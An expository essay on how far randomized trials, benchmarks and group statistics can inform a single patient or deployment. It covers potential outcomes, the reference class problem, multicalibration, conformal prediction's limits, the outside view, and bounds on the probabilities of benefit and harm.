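# From Population Averages to Particular Cases: What Trials and Benchmarks Can and Cannot Say About One Individual or Deployment

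## Averages, individual cases and the gap between them

A randomized controlled trial assigns people by chance either to receive a treatment or to go without it, and compares how the two groups fare. The result describes groups, but most people who consult it have a single case in mind, such as a doctor's patient, a head teacher's school, or a piece of work a company might give to an AI system. How much we can infer about one case from a group result is an old question in medicine and statistics, and it also matters to philosophers who study probability and causation.

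*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with an invented trial of a new drug for a deadly disease. One thousand patients receive the drug and another thousand do not.

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated (1,000 patients) | 490 | 510 | 49% |
| Untreated (1,000 patients) | 210 | 790 | 21% |
| Difference | | | 28 percentage points |

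The drug works in the sense that a group of patients does better with it than without it. The right conclusion for a new patient depends on which of three questions she is asking, and people often confuse them.

If a patient is already taking the drug and wants to know what will happen to her, she needs only the top row of the table. Her chance of recovery is about 49% if she resembles the people in the trial. If she has yet to decide, she needs to know what difference the drug would make to her, so she has to compare both rows, 49% against 21%. If she has taken the drug and recovered, she may want to know whether the drug was the reason. She can't find that out from the table, because some treated patients would presumably have recovered anyway, and there is no way to tell from the trial which ones.

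Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, illustrate these distinctions with a real lawsuit. In 2014 more than three thousand women sued Pfizer in the United States, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court found no adequate case for the general claim at the three lower doses, but was willing to consider it at the highest dose, 80 mg. In the two test cases, it found that the plaintiffs had not established the individual claim. Dawid and Musio point out that the individual question is odd because, unlike a forecast, it involves no unknown event to which a probability could be attached. We already know that the woman took the drug and developed diabetes, but not whether the drug caused the diabetes.

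### Potential outcomes

Statisticians usually make the question about difference exact with potential outcomes, which Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin revived in 1974. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1), which would follow with the intervention, and Y(0), which would follow without it. The individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0). A textbook section, *Need for individual causal effects*, describes eight imaginary patients who could have either a new operation or the standard treatment, and lists how many years each would live under both.

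| Patient | Age | Years with standard treatment, Y(0) | Years with new surgery, Y(1) | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | 81 | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| John | 68 | 13 | 14 | +1 |
| Torey | 72 | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Ruth | 70 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Joyce | 66 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Robert | 81 | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Nick | 72 | 6 | 1 | −5 |
| Caren | 76 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Mean | | 7 | 5 | −2 |

The average effect is the mean of the last column, a loss of two years. Effect heterogeneity is the variation within that column, which runs from a loss of six years to a gain of two. A subgroup average effect, also called the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), is the mean among patients who share a stated characteristic. For the two patients aged 81, the CATE is a loss of half a year, which describes neither of them, since Peter gains two years and Robert loses three.

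No real study can fill in such a table. If Joyce has the standard treatment, her doctors see her live four more years and never learn that the new surgery would have left her one. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect of a treatment on that unit. Holland stresses the word "observe" because people can still learn about individual effects by adding assumptions. His example is a light switch. Someone who flicks it and sees the lamp come on concludes that the switch caused it, because she assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark and that earlier flicks have no lasting effect. She would be less sure if the lamp had been flickering by itself all evening. Such assumptions are reasonable for much laboratory equipment,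 but they don't hold for a disease that a patient either survives or does not, or for another of Holland's examples, a child who spends fourth grade on either a new arithmetic course or the old one.

Holland's alternative, which he calls the statistical solution, is to estimate the average effect instead of individual effects. It relies on the fact that the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. In the table above, the average of the individual effects is −2, and so is 5 − 7. A large trial can therefore estimate the first mean from one set of patients and the second from another, without seeing both numbers for anyone. Random assignment matters because each set has to represent the whole group. Suppose a doctor knew the entire table and gave the new surgery only to John, Peter and Torey, who gain from it. Those three would live 11 years on average and the other five 5.4.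 A naive comparison would suggest that the surgery adds 5.6 years, when giving it to everyone would shorten average survival by two years.

A trial estimates the average effect, but Holland warns that this average may be irrelevant to a particular unit if individual effects vary widely. The average applies to everyone only if the effect is constant, meaning that the treatment adds the same amount to each person's outcome. Researchers can partly test this assumption by estimating the effect in several subgroups. The assumption is false if the estimates truly differ, but it may be false even if they agree, because effects can vary within subgroups.

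In the drug trial, the effect cannot be the same for every patient if each has two fixed potential outcomes. A patient's individual effect is +1 (she recovers only with the drug), 0 (the drug makes no difference) or −1 (she recovers only without it), so nobody has an effect of 0.28. That figure means 28 more recoveries for every hundred patients treated, and many different mixtures of +1, 0 and −1 would produce it. Mueller and Pearl give the example of a trial in which 10% of patients die in each arm. The drug might have no effect on anyone's survival, or it might save a tenth of the patients and kill another tenth. A health ministry that counts only deaths might be indifferent between these possibilities, but a patient offered the drug for mild pain relief would care which was true.

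A bigger trial does not remove this difficulty. Kucharski's *The popularity of the average* describes an experiment by Sam Zhang and colleagues on how people read scientific charts. One made-up example compared aggressiveness in players of violent and non-violent video games. Increasing the number of players from 100 to 800 narrows the error bars around the two averages but leaves the spread among individual players as wide as before. Readers often took the narrower bars to mean that they could predict individuals better, and some experts in the study made the same mistake.

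The average is enough for some purposes, such as choosing between crop treatments, because a farmer sells the whole harvest. Neyman, thinking of crop trials, wrote in 1935 that if two treatments gave the same average yield, whether they affected single plots differently was "uninteresting and academic" (quoted in *Problem of causal inference*, the next section of the same textbook). Something similar can hold in medicine. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) discuss the 49% and 21% figures and argue that a doctor who knows nothing further about a group of similar patients should treat them all, because 49% is then the highest recovery rate that any policy can reach. Mueller and Pearl would also weigh the chance that the drug harms someone who would have recovered without it, but the trial alone gives only a range for that chance.

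This disagreement stems from a doubt about potential outcomes themselves. Dawid and Senn think both outcomes can be called real only if the present state of the world completely fixes the future, and they prefer to work with two probabilities for each patient, one under each treatment. On that view, the drug could have produced the same trial results by raising every patient's chance of recovery by the same 28 points.

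### From the trial to the patient

So far we have assumed that the new patient resembles the people in the trial. In practice, applying the trial's results to her takes two inferences. The first is from the people studied to a different population, such as the patients at her hospital, and the second is from that population to her.

The average effect differs between populations when subgroups respond differently and the populations contain them in different proportions, as *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) explains. Suppose a drug raises recovery by 40 points in patients under 60 and by 10 points in older patients. In a trial where 60% of patients are under 60, the average effect is 28 points. In a hospital where only 20% are under 60, it is 16 points, even if the trial had no flaws.

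Trials are rarely representative, and Dawid and Senn think it is a mistake to expect them to be. Entry criteria don't ensure that participants are typical even of the people who meet them. One of Dawid and Senn's examples is TARGET, a study of painkillers for osteoarthritis. Some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen, under nearly identical protocols. The randomized groups matched well within each half of the study, but patients in the two halves differed in important ways from the outset. Outcomes differed between the halves even among patients taking lumiracoxib.

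Trial results can still be useful elsewhere, but only some parts of them are likely to apply. An effect may have the same direction in a new setting but a different size, and the direction can be enough to decide whether to treat. A ratio sometimes carries over better than a raw quantity. For example, to compare two formulations of a drug, researchers commonly give both, on separate days, to young, healthy volunteers and measure how much reaches the blood. They don't expect frail elderly patients to show the same blood levels, but they assume the ratio between the two formulations will be about the same.

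Inferring from a population to one member relies on exchangeability. A new case is exchangeable with the cases studied if nothing known about it distinguishes it from them. A doctor then has no reason to give a new patient a different chance of recovery from anyone else in the group, and can use the group's recovery rate under each treatment as the patient's own. Exchangeability is a judgment based on what people know, so exchangeable cases can still differ in ways nobody knows about. A surgeon who knew only the ages of the eight patients above would have to treat Robert and Peter as exchangeable, although the new operation shortens one man's life and lengthens the other's.

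Once the doctor learns that the patient has a failing kidney, and has reason to think kidney function affects recovery, the overall 49% is no longer the obvious estimate for that patient. The doctor could use the recovery rate for a narrower group, if the trial recorded kidney function and included enough similar patients. But each person belongs to many groups with different recovery rates, and choosing among them is called the reference class problem.

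Scores for AI systems raise the same questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score these systems, usually by the share of tasks solved. A company that reads "49%" still has to infer how well the system will do on its own kind of work, and then on the particular job it needs done. But it can run the system several times on one task, or try two systems on the same task, which a doctor can seldom do with treatments for one patient.

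In the 1830s, physicians in Paris argued over the gap between group results and the individual patient. Pierre Louis, a hospital doctor, had counted outcomes in 77 pneumonia patients treated by bleeding, then a favoured remedy. Alfredo Morabia, in the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy*, reports that 44% died among those whose bleeding began in the first four days of illness, against 25% among those whose bleeding began later. Critics of this "numerical method" objected to the counting itself. Tröhler (2020), in *The French road to Gavarret’s clinical application of probabilistic thinking Part 2*, quotes an objection from an 1835 report to the Academy of Sciences that statistics treats a man only "as a fraction of the species". Two years later, at the Academy of Medicine, the clinician Benigno Risueño d'Amador asked what would happen to the minority if doctors gave everyone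 the treatment that suited the majority. Louis had already argued that doctors have to count because nobody can assess a single case exactly. The physiologist Claude Bernard revived the objection in 1865. He wrote that a physician who averages the symptoms of many patients describes no patient found in nature, and that a surgeon who knows that two in five die of an operation still does not know whether the next patient will. Bernard wanted to find out by experiment why some died and others lived. Morabia, in the James Lind Library's *Claude Bernard statistics and comparative trials*, corrects the common reading of Bernard as an enemy of medical statistics. Bernard accepted that doctors would need statistics until they understood causes, and he praised the comparison that had shown the benefit of bleeding for pneumonia to be an illusion.

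## Assigning a probability to a single case

A doctor usually estimates one patient's probability of an outcome from its frequency in a group, which philosophers call a reference class. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) describes a woman from a population in which 3% of people have a heart attack within ten years. If she has diabetes, smokes, or is an athlete, her doctor will suspect that 3% is wrong for her but may not know what number to use instead. The logician John Venn raised the problem of choosing a reference class in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Hans Reichenbach later gave the problem its standard form and proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

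Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, test such rules on a puzzle about gatecrashers at a rodeo, which L. Jonathan Cohen invented in 1977 and Renée Bolinger later modified. A thousand people attended and only ten paid. The puzzle is whether Alfred, an attendee who was Canadian and a former boy scout, paid.

| Class | Members | Paid | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
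| Everyone at the rodeo | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Boy scouts | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Canadians | 3 | 2 | 67% |

Reichenbach's rule excludes the class in the first row, since the other two lie inside it. But neither the scouts nor the Canadians contain the other group, so the rule can't rank them. The narrowest class, Canadian scouts, contains only Alfred, so its only statistic is the fact we are trying to find out. The word "reliable" is also a problem, because how much data is enough is a matter of judgment. Someone might prefer the scouts because there are ten of them and only three Canadians, but ten is also a small number.

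The figures happen to settle whether Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one of them was a Canadian scout. If Alfred is the only Canadian scout, he paid. Changing the total to eleven fixes this slip, because Alfred then may or may not have paid.

The rule does work in some cases. Roth and Tolbert recall an incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a white woman held out her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin, a member of the club, and ordered him to fetch her coat. She presumably took him for an attendant because most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were. But she ignored a narrower class, black men out of uniform, which included no attendants because every attendant wore a uniform.

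Wesley Salmon proposed in 1977 that a proper reference class should be objectively homogeneous, meaning that no further division of it changes the probability of the outcome. There would then be no reason to look for a narrower class. Roth and Tolbert object that nobody can find or verify an objectively homogeneous class with finite data, because the condition applies to every possible division.

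The 1,000 treated patients in Mueller and Pearl's invented trial, 49% of whom recovered, show why. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each patient define about a million (2²⁰) combinations. Most combinations would contain no patients, and most of the rest would contain only one, whose "recovery rate" is either 0% or 100%. Those rates would differ from 49% even if the class were homogeneous. Coarser divisions leave enough patients to test, but a statistician who tries twenty irrelevant divisions at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one false positive. And even if no test finds a difference, recovery rates may still differ by a characteristic that nobody recorded, or by one that separates off too few patients for the difference to show up. Researchers who choose subgroups in a trial face the same trade-off.

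Edward Cheng, a legal scholar, suggested in 2009 that courts could treat the choice of reference class as a choice between statistical models. His main tool was Akaike's information criterion, a score that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalizes it for each extra parameter. A University of Kent blog post on the proposal says its advantage is that lawyers could choose between classes consistently, and raises the possibility of using something similar in medicine. That would be better than picking whichever class suits one's client. But a consistently chosen class isn't necessarily homogeneous, and the criterion can only compare classes that someone has proposed.

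### Probability as degree of belief

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem also arises for the main interpretations of probability that don't define it as a frequency. If a probability is a physical tendency to produce an outcome, it depends on which conditions we hold fixed. If it is the support that evidence lends to a hypothesis, it depends on which evidence we count. Subjectivists take probabilities to be degrees of belief. Those who allow any coherent set of beliefs must allow someone to be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, which makes probability a poor guide to action. Those who require beliefs to fit the observed frequencies have to say which frequencies. Hájek's remedy is to treat every probability as conditional on a class. The three figures for Alfred then no longer contradict one another, but Hájek concedes that a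 person who has to act still needs to know which one to use.

Philosophers of medicine have argued about the same point. Doctors often tell patients that a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, would cut their risk of a heart attack over ten years, say from 3% to 2%. In *Epidemiological Evidence*, Fuller (2020) asks what "their risk" could mean. He thinks evidence-based medicine treats it as a propensity, a tendency in the patient, like the tendency of a loaded die to land on six.

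Fuller doubts that trials measure an individual patient's propensity. A heart attack usually happens when a fatty plaque ruptures in a coronary artery and a clot cuts off the blood supply, and it is far from obvious that chance governs this process. If it does not, each patient's true risk is either 0% or 100%, not 3%. If it does, patients' propensities probably differ a great deal, since the observed risk of a heart attack or stroke ranges from under 1% to over 50% across common groups of patients. Researchers also get their figure by counting outcomes in a group, rather than by inspecting the patient as they might inspect a die, counting its faces and checking its weight. Finally, Fuller worries that if everybody is thought to carry a personal risk that a drug would lower, everybody will look like a patient who would benefit from the drug.

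He proposes reading the 3% as a credence, or rational degree of belief. The doctor is like someone who has drawn a ball from an urn in which three balls in every hundred stand for a heart attack, and who must wait ten years to see its colour. A second urn, for treated patients, has two such balls in every hundred. She can compare the urns and decide about the statin without claiming to know anything about tendencies inside this patient.

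Devanesan replies that Fuller still hasn't dealt with the hard part, which is deciding which patients go into the urn. His most difficult example for Fuller is a patient who takes two drugs that researchers have studied only separately. The effects might add up, cancel out or do harm in combination, and he says that without evidence on the interaction, the doctor can't rationally adopt any credence. That seems too strong, because the doctor may have to treat the patient anyway, and Devanesan accepts that people form reasonably accurate credences from mixed evidence all the time. He would prefer doctors to get probabilities from a causal model of how the risk factors work together, using the group frequencies as evidence for the model.

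Fuller and Devanesan differ more in emphasis than in substance. Fuller explains what the number means, while Devanesan asks which number to use, and Fuller concedes at the end of his article that his credence rests on a fact about the population rather than on facts particular to the person. They do disagree about who should work on the remaining problem. Devanesan regards it as a matter of causal and statistical modelling, whereas Fuller still held in 2026 that it needs philosophical analysis, according to UC Irvine's *Epidemiological Medicine* (2026), the announcement of a talk on his book.

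### Many predictions at once

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) holds that every probability comes from a method that reduces a situation to a few features and then turns them into a number. He therefore gives up the search for one correct figure. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they had presumably reduced her to a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up how often such women develop the disease, though other doctors might have used other features.

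Höltgen argues that such numbers are useful if they are calibrated on a set of cases, meaning that the predictions add up to the number of events that occur. If a clinic gives 100 patients a probability of 60% and another 100 a probability of 90%, it should see about 150 events. Someone who cares equally about each of the 200 outcomes can plan with that total. Höltgen proves a more general version: if two policies' predictions are calibrated on every set of cases with the same value at stake, the policy with the higher expected value produces the higher total value. This guarantee is much less useful to a patient thinking about her own case than to an insurer, who doesn't need to know which 150 patients will be affected.

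Calibration on the whole population is also a weak requirement, since a model can meet it by giving everybody the overall average. Multicalibration is stricter. A model is multicalibrated for a chosen collection of groups if its average prediction matches the observed frequency, to within a small error ε, in every one of those groups at once:

|average of f(e) in S − average of F(e) in S| ≤ ε, for every group S in the collection

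Here f(e) is the prediction for person e, and F(e) is 1 if the outcome occurs for that person and 0 if it doesn't. The groups may overlap, and some may depend on the model itself, such as everyone to whom it gives a 20% chance. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). They showed that a multicalibrated model exists for any collection of large groups, and that it can be only slightly more complex than the description of the groups. The amount of data needed depends mainly on ε and on how rare the rarest group is. Adding more groups requires little extra data, because the amount grows only with the logarithm of their number.

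So a model can match the frequencies for scouts, Canadians and the whole population at the same time, but these frequencies don't determine Alfred's probability. Suppose that, in the version with eleven payers, the model gives Alfred any probability p between 0 and 1. Suppose also that its predictions add up to 9 − p for the other nine scouts, 2 − p for the other two Canadians, and p for the remaining 988 people. The model then matches all three frequencies exactly, whatever p is.

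Roth and Tolbert argue that this looseness decreases as predictions multiply, because disagreement between two models is itself a source of evidence. Their argument counters the worry that hospitals and banks will choose arbitrarily between models that fit the evidence equally well but treat thousands of people differently.

Suppose a hospital has two models that predict the chance that a discharged patient will be readmitted within twelve weeks. Both match the observed rates in every group checked so far, yet for many patients their predictions differ by more than five percentage points. The hospital splits these patients into two groups according to which model gives the higher figure, because differences in opposite directions could otherwise cancel out. At least one group contains half or more of these patients. Say that group makes up a tenth of all patients, and that within it the first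 model's predictions average 40% and the second's 20%.

The hospital can look up how many patients in that group came back. The rate can't be close to both 40% and 20%, so at least one model is wrong by ten points or more. If the rate is 22%, the first model was 18 points too high on average, and the hospital can lower that model's predictions for the group by 18 points, stopping at zero. This reduces the model's Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, by at least 0.1 × 0.18², or about 0.003. Then the hospital compares the models again. Each correction removes some error, and the error can't fall below zero, so the corrections have to end. They end only when the models differ substantially for at most a small share of patients.

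Roth, Tolbert and Scott Weinstein had proved this in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022). Roth and Tolbert add an example of how much computation and data the process needs. Two models that start with Brier scores of at most 0.1 should end up within five percentage points of each other for 95% of patients, with 95% confidence, after about 800 rounds and with at most 34,000 patient records. These figures leave out constant factors. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) includes the constant in the limit on rounds, which comes to 25,600 at the same settings. That is still little work for a computer. Recording more facts about each patient does not increase the number of patient records required.

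Behzad and colleagues also ran the procedure for the first time, on five datasets common in fairness research, covering subjects such as crime, credit and income. They built pairs of models with similar accuracy but conflicting predictions, and the procedure quickly made the two models in each pair almost identical. They also extended it to average effects within subgroups, where two methods can give different estimates of how much a treatment helps a given kind of person.

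None of this gives an individual patient her own probability. The corrections apply to whole groups, so when the hospital takes 18 points off everybody in the disputed group, some patients' forecasts may move further from the truth. Two models can also agree and both be wrong. If each gives 30% to everyone in a group where half the patients have a 10% chance and half a 50% chance, the procedure doesn't start because the models don't disagree. The guarantee also leaves out up to 5% of patients, and the doctor's patient may be one of them. Roth and Tolbert say that their result does not solve the problem for single predictions. It does mean that an institution with two conflicting models, as hospitals with competing risk scores often have, need not simply pick one.

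Individual predictions can be unstable even when only one method is used. In *Observational Multiplicity*, George, Needell and Ustun (2025) note that a model has to learn probabilities from outcomes that either happened or did not. A patient with a 30% chance of readmission is recorded only as readmitted or not. If chance had produced different outcomes for some past patients, the same method would have learned from different labels and might give a new patient a different probability. George and colleagues propose measuring how much each person's prediction could change for this reason.

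### Ranges that are right on average

A forecaster can also give a range. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor telling a patient that, given her age, family history and symptoms, she can expect her blood pressure to fall by 10 to 15 mmHg. The doctor would like such statements to be right 95% of the time. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the 1990s onwards, achieves that rate without assuming anything about how blood pressure depends on the patient's characteristics.

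In a simple version, a statistician divides past patients into two sets. She fits any prediction model to the first set and measures the size of its errors on the second. If the second set has 99 patients, she ranks their 99 errors and takes the 95th smallest, say 6 mmHg. The range for each new patient is then the model's prediction plus or minus 6 mmHg. If the new patient is exchangeable with the 99, the model's error for that patient is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95. This holds even if the model predicts poorly, although the ranges will then be wide.

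The 95% is an average over everyone who might come to the clinic. Barber and colleagues point out that the doctor's ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right for more than 95% of the others. If the under-25s were 4% of patients, a success rate of 99% among the rest would keep the average at 95%.

Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee, without assumptions, that each patient's range has a 95% chance of containing her outcome. When patients' characteristics vary continuously, a method with this guarantee would have to give ranges of infinite expected length at almost every combination of characteristics. No past patient matches the new one exactly, so unless we assume that similar patients tend to have similar outcomes, past data put no limit on what might happen to patients exactly like her.

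Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible: 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to use ranges that are right 99.5% of the time overall. Even if all the misses, 0.5% of patients, fell in one group of the minimum size, they would affect only 5% of that group. But such ranges are usually much wider, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. The guarantee becomes practical if it covers only groups chosen in advance, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35, and if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. Where groups overlap, their method gives each patient the widest range that any of the patient's groups requires. This handles the reference class problem cautiously, but it has no obvious counterpart when the forecast is a single probability,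 since neither 67% nor 90% is the safe choice for Alfred.

Stronger assumptions allow stronger guarantees. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives the impossibility again from classical statistics and contrasts it with the textbook case in which outcomes follow a straight-line relationship with normally distributed noise of constant spread. In that case, the standard range has exactly 95% coverage at every combination of characteristics, but this guarantee is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Even if they hold, the 95% applies to the whole group of people who share the patient's recorded characteristics, and they may still differ in ways that nobody recorded.

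The average guarantee limits how many patients can face a high chance of a miss. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) derives such limits from Markov's inequality. If the overall chance of a miss is at most 5%, no more than a tenth of patients can face a 50% chance of one, because otherwise they alone would push the average above 5%. The limit doesn't show which patients these are. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes looking for them by training a second model to predict, from patients' characteristics, whether the range will contain the outcome. If that model consistently beats a constant guess of 95%, coverage must vary between patients. If it doesn't, coverage may still vary, since a better model might have beaten the guess.

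### The outside view

People who have to forecast one project or one illness can't wait for a solution. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered a practical policy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). They had noticed that forecasters tend to reason from the details of the case, which Kahneman later called the inside view, and to neglect how similar cases turned out, which he called the outside view. Their procedure begins with the class. The forecaster picks a set of comparable cases, finds out how their outcomes were distributed, makes her own estimate for the case at hand, and then moves that estimate towards the class average:

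corrected estimate = class average + c × (own estimate − class average)

The number c runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well such estimates usually predict results. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. If c is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 8,800.

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, describes a team in Israel that Kahneman joined to write a school curriculum. Its members estimated that they would need between 18 and 30 months. When someone asked one member, an expert on curriculum development, about similar teams, he recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team took eight years. The expert's own estimate had been as optimistic as anyone's because he had not thought to use what he knew about the other teams.

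The policy corrects a real fault, but it takes the choice of reference class as given. The expert compared his team with others that had started a new curriculum from scratch. A colleague might have preferred teams with the same funding, or projects of any kind run by the same ministry, and each class could have had a different average. Two forecasters can therefore follow the procedure and still disagree, and one who looks up the figures first can pick the class that supports the answer she wanted. Naming the class beforehand prevents that, though it doesn't show that the class was a good one. Forecasters can also try several plausible classes. If the figures are close, the choice matters little, but if they range from 67% to 90%, the decision-maker should probably see both.

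## What a randomized trial logically implies about one person

Even if a trial has no flaws and a new patient comes from the population it studied, the recovery rates with and without the drug only set limits on how often the drug makes a difference. They don't give the exact frequency. If every patient has one fixed outcome with the drug and one without it, there are four kinds of patient: those who recover either way, those who recover only with the drug, those who recover only without it, and those who recover neither way. The probability of benefit is the share who recover only with the drug, and the probability of harm is the share who recover only without it.

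Let p be the recovery rate among treated patients and q the rate among untreated patients. Because chance decided who got the drug, both groups contain the four kinds in the same proportions, apart from sampling error. So:

p = share who recover either way + probability of benefit

q = share who recover either way + probability of harm

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the average effect, p − q, is the probability of benefit minus the probability of harm. Harm can't be less than zero, so benefit must be at least p − q. Benefit can't exceed p, because everyone who benefits recovers when treated. Nor can it exceed 1 − q, because nobody who benefits recovers when untreated. This gives the bounds:

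max(0, p − q) ≤ probability of benefit ≤ min(p, 1 − q)

probability of harm = probability of benefit − (p − q)

In the invented drug trial, where 49% of treated and 21% of untreated patients recovered, the probability of benefit lies between 28% and 49%, and the probability of harm between 0% and 21%. The two extreme populations look like this:

| Kind of patient | Least possible harm | Most possible harm |
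|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 21% | 0% |
| Recovers only with the drug | 28% | 49% |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0% | 21% |
| Recovers neither way | 51% | 30% |

Both populations would produce the same trial results. The range shrinks to a single figure only if everyone in one arm of the trial has the same outcome. If nobody survived a disease untreated, for example, every treated patient who survived would have survived because of the drug. Dawid and Senn call this "a most unusual state of affairs".

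The same ambiguity affects the number needed to treat, a popular summary of trial results. It is supposed to be the number of patients a doctor must treat to prevent one more bad outcome. Researchers usually calculate it as 1 divided by the average effect, which here gives about 3.6 patients. Mueller and Pearl object that this counts net recoveries. In the population with the most harm, the drug saves about one in two patients who take it and kills about one in five.

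Assuming that the drug harms nobody, which statisticians call monotonicity, gives a single figure for the probability of benefit: the average effect, 28%. The assumption may be reasonable for a treatment with no known way of causing serious harm, but this trial can't confirm it, because the population with the most harm fits the results equally well.

A weaker assumption is that patients who would recover without the drug are at least as likely as other patients to recover with it. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, report that this kind of positive association is often reasonable in practice and can narrow the bounds considerably. In the drug trial, at least 49% of the 21% who would recover untreated would then also recover with the drug, or about 10% of all patients. The probability of benefit is therefore at most 39% and the probability of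 harm at most 11%.

Recorded facts about the patients can also narrow the range, because the bounds apply within each subgroup. Suppose the trial's patients are split equally between two types. In the first, 80% recover with the drug and 10% without it. In the second, 18% recover with it and 32% without it. The overall rates are still 49% and 21%, but the drug must harm at least 14% of the second type, which is 7% of all patients. The overall probability of benefit must therefore be at least 35%.

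Dividing patients into subgroups may not reveal differences in how many benefit or are harmed. Wu and Wang describe two subgroups in which treatment raises survival from 40% to 60%. In one, 20% of patients benefit and none are harmed, while in the other 50% benefit and 30% are harmed. A trial would show the same average effect in both subgroups.

### What patients' own choices reveal

Adding a survey of patients who choose their own treatment can sometimes separate groups like these. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived the method in 2000, and Mueller and Pearl illustrate it with a fuller version of the drug trial that includes both sexes. Men and women have practically the same results: 49% recover with the drug and 21% without it. After regulators approve the drug, a survey follows 2,000 women and 2,000 men who are free to take it or not, and 70% of each sex take it.

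| Recovery in the survey | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug (1,400 of each sex) | 27% | 70% |
| Avoided the drug (600 of each sex) | 70% | 70% |
| Everyone | 40% | 70% |

The survey alone is not enough to estimate the drug's average effect, because the people who chose the drug may have been sicker to begin with. But combining the survey with the trial shows that the drug benefits 28% of women and harms none, while it benefits 49% of men and harms 21%.

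The figures for men follow from comparing three recovery rates. When men choose for themselves, 70% recover, but only 49% would recover if all of them took the drug. A man who recovers when free to choose but would die if made to take the drug must have avoided it. The drug would therefore kill at least 21% of men. Similarly, only 21% would recover if no man took the drug. A man who recovers when free to choose but would die untreated must have taken the drug, so it would save at least 49% of men. The trial had already set 21% and 49% as upper limits, so both figures are exact.

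For women, the survey lowers the upper limit instead. Any woman in the survey who would benefit from the drug must either have taken it and recovered or not taken it and died. The first group is 19% of all women and the second 9%, so at most 28% can benefit. The trial implies that at least 28% benefit, and more if the drug harms anyone, so it harms no women.

Patients' choices are informative because they reflect things that researchers did not record. A patient may know that the disease is advanced, or that a relative reacted badly to a similar drug. These unrecorded differences, called confounding, usually make surveys a poor guide to whether a treatment works. They help here because the trial has already measured the average effect, and patients' choices in the survey separate them into groups by something related to their individual effects.

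Mueller and Pearl explain the idea with their simpler trial, in which 10% of patients die in each arm. If everyone survived when free to choose whether to take the drug, the drug could not be harmless. The 10% who die when everyone takes it would have to be people who normally avoid it and survive. By the same reasoning, another 10% would have to be people who normally take it and would die without it.

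Statisticians can go further and calculate how each group would have fared under the treatment it did not choose. Men who chose the drug make up 70% of all men, and 70% of them recovered, so they account for 49% of all men. That is the entire recovery rate in the treated arm of the trial. It follows that no man who avoided the drug would have recovered with it. Repeating the calculation for each group gives this table:

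| | Recover with the drug | Recover without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Women who chose it | 27% | 0% |
| Women who avoided it | 100% | 70% |
| Men who chose it | 70% | 0% |
| Men who avoided it | 0% | 70% |

Every row contains a 0% or a 100%. Sarvet and Stensrud's *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) points out that this is strange, because the men always avoid whichever choice would have meant certain death. Exact answers require such certainties, and Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that they built the example to produce them. With less convenient survey figures, Dawid and Senn get a probability of benefit between 28% and 40% and a probability of harm between 0% and 12%. These ranges are narrower than those from the trial alone, but they don't show whether the drug harms anyone.

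The method also assumes that the trial and the survey include the same sort of people, who would make the same choices if free to choose, and who would respond the same way whether they chose the drug or a researcher assigned it. Dawid and Senn think this is even less plausible than the usual assumption that trial patients resemble the patients a doctor will see. Mueller and Pearl themselves mention that trials have strict health criteria, and that taking part creates fears and expectations that can affect how patients respond.

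The data can sometimes show that an assumption is false. The men who chose the drug and recovered can't outnumber the men who would recover if all took it. In the example both figures are exactly 49%, so if 71% of the choosers had recovered instead of 70%, the two studies would have contradicted each other. Finding no contradiction doesn't prove that the assumptions are true.

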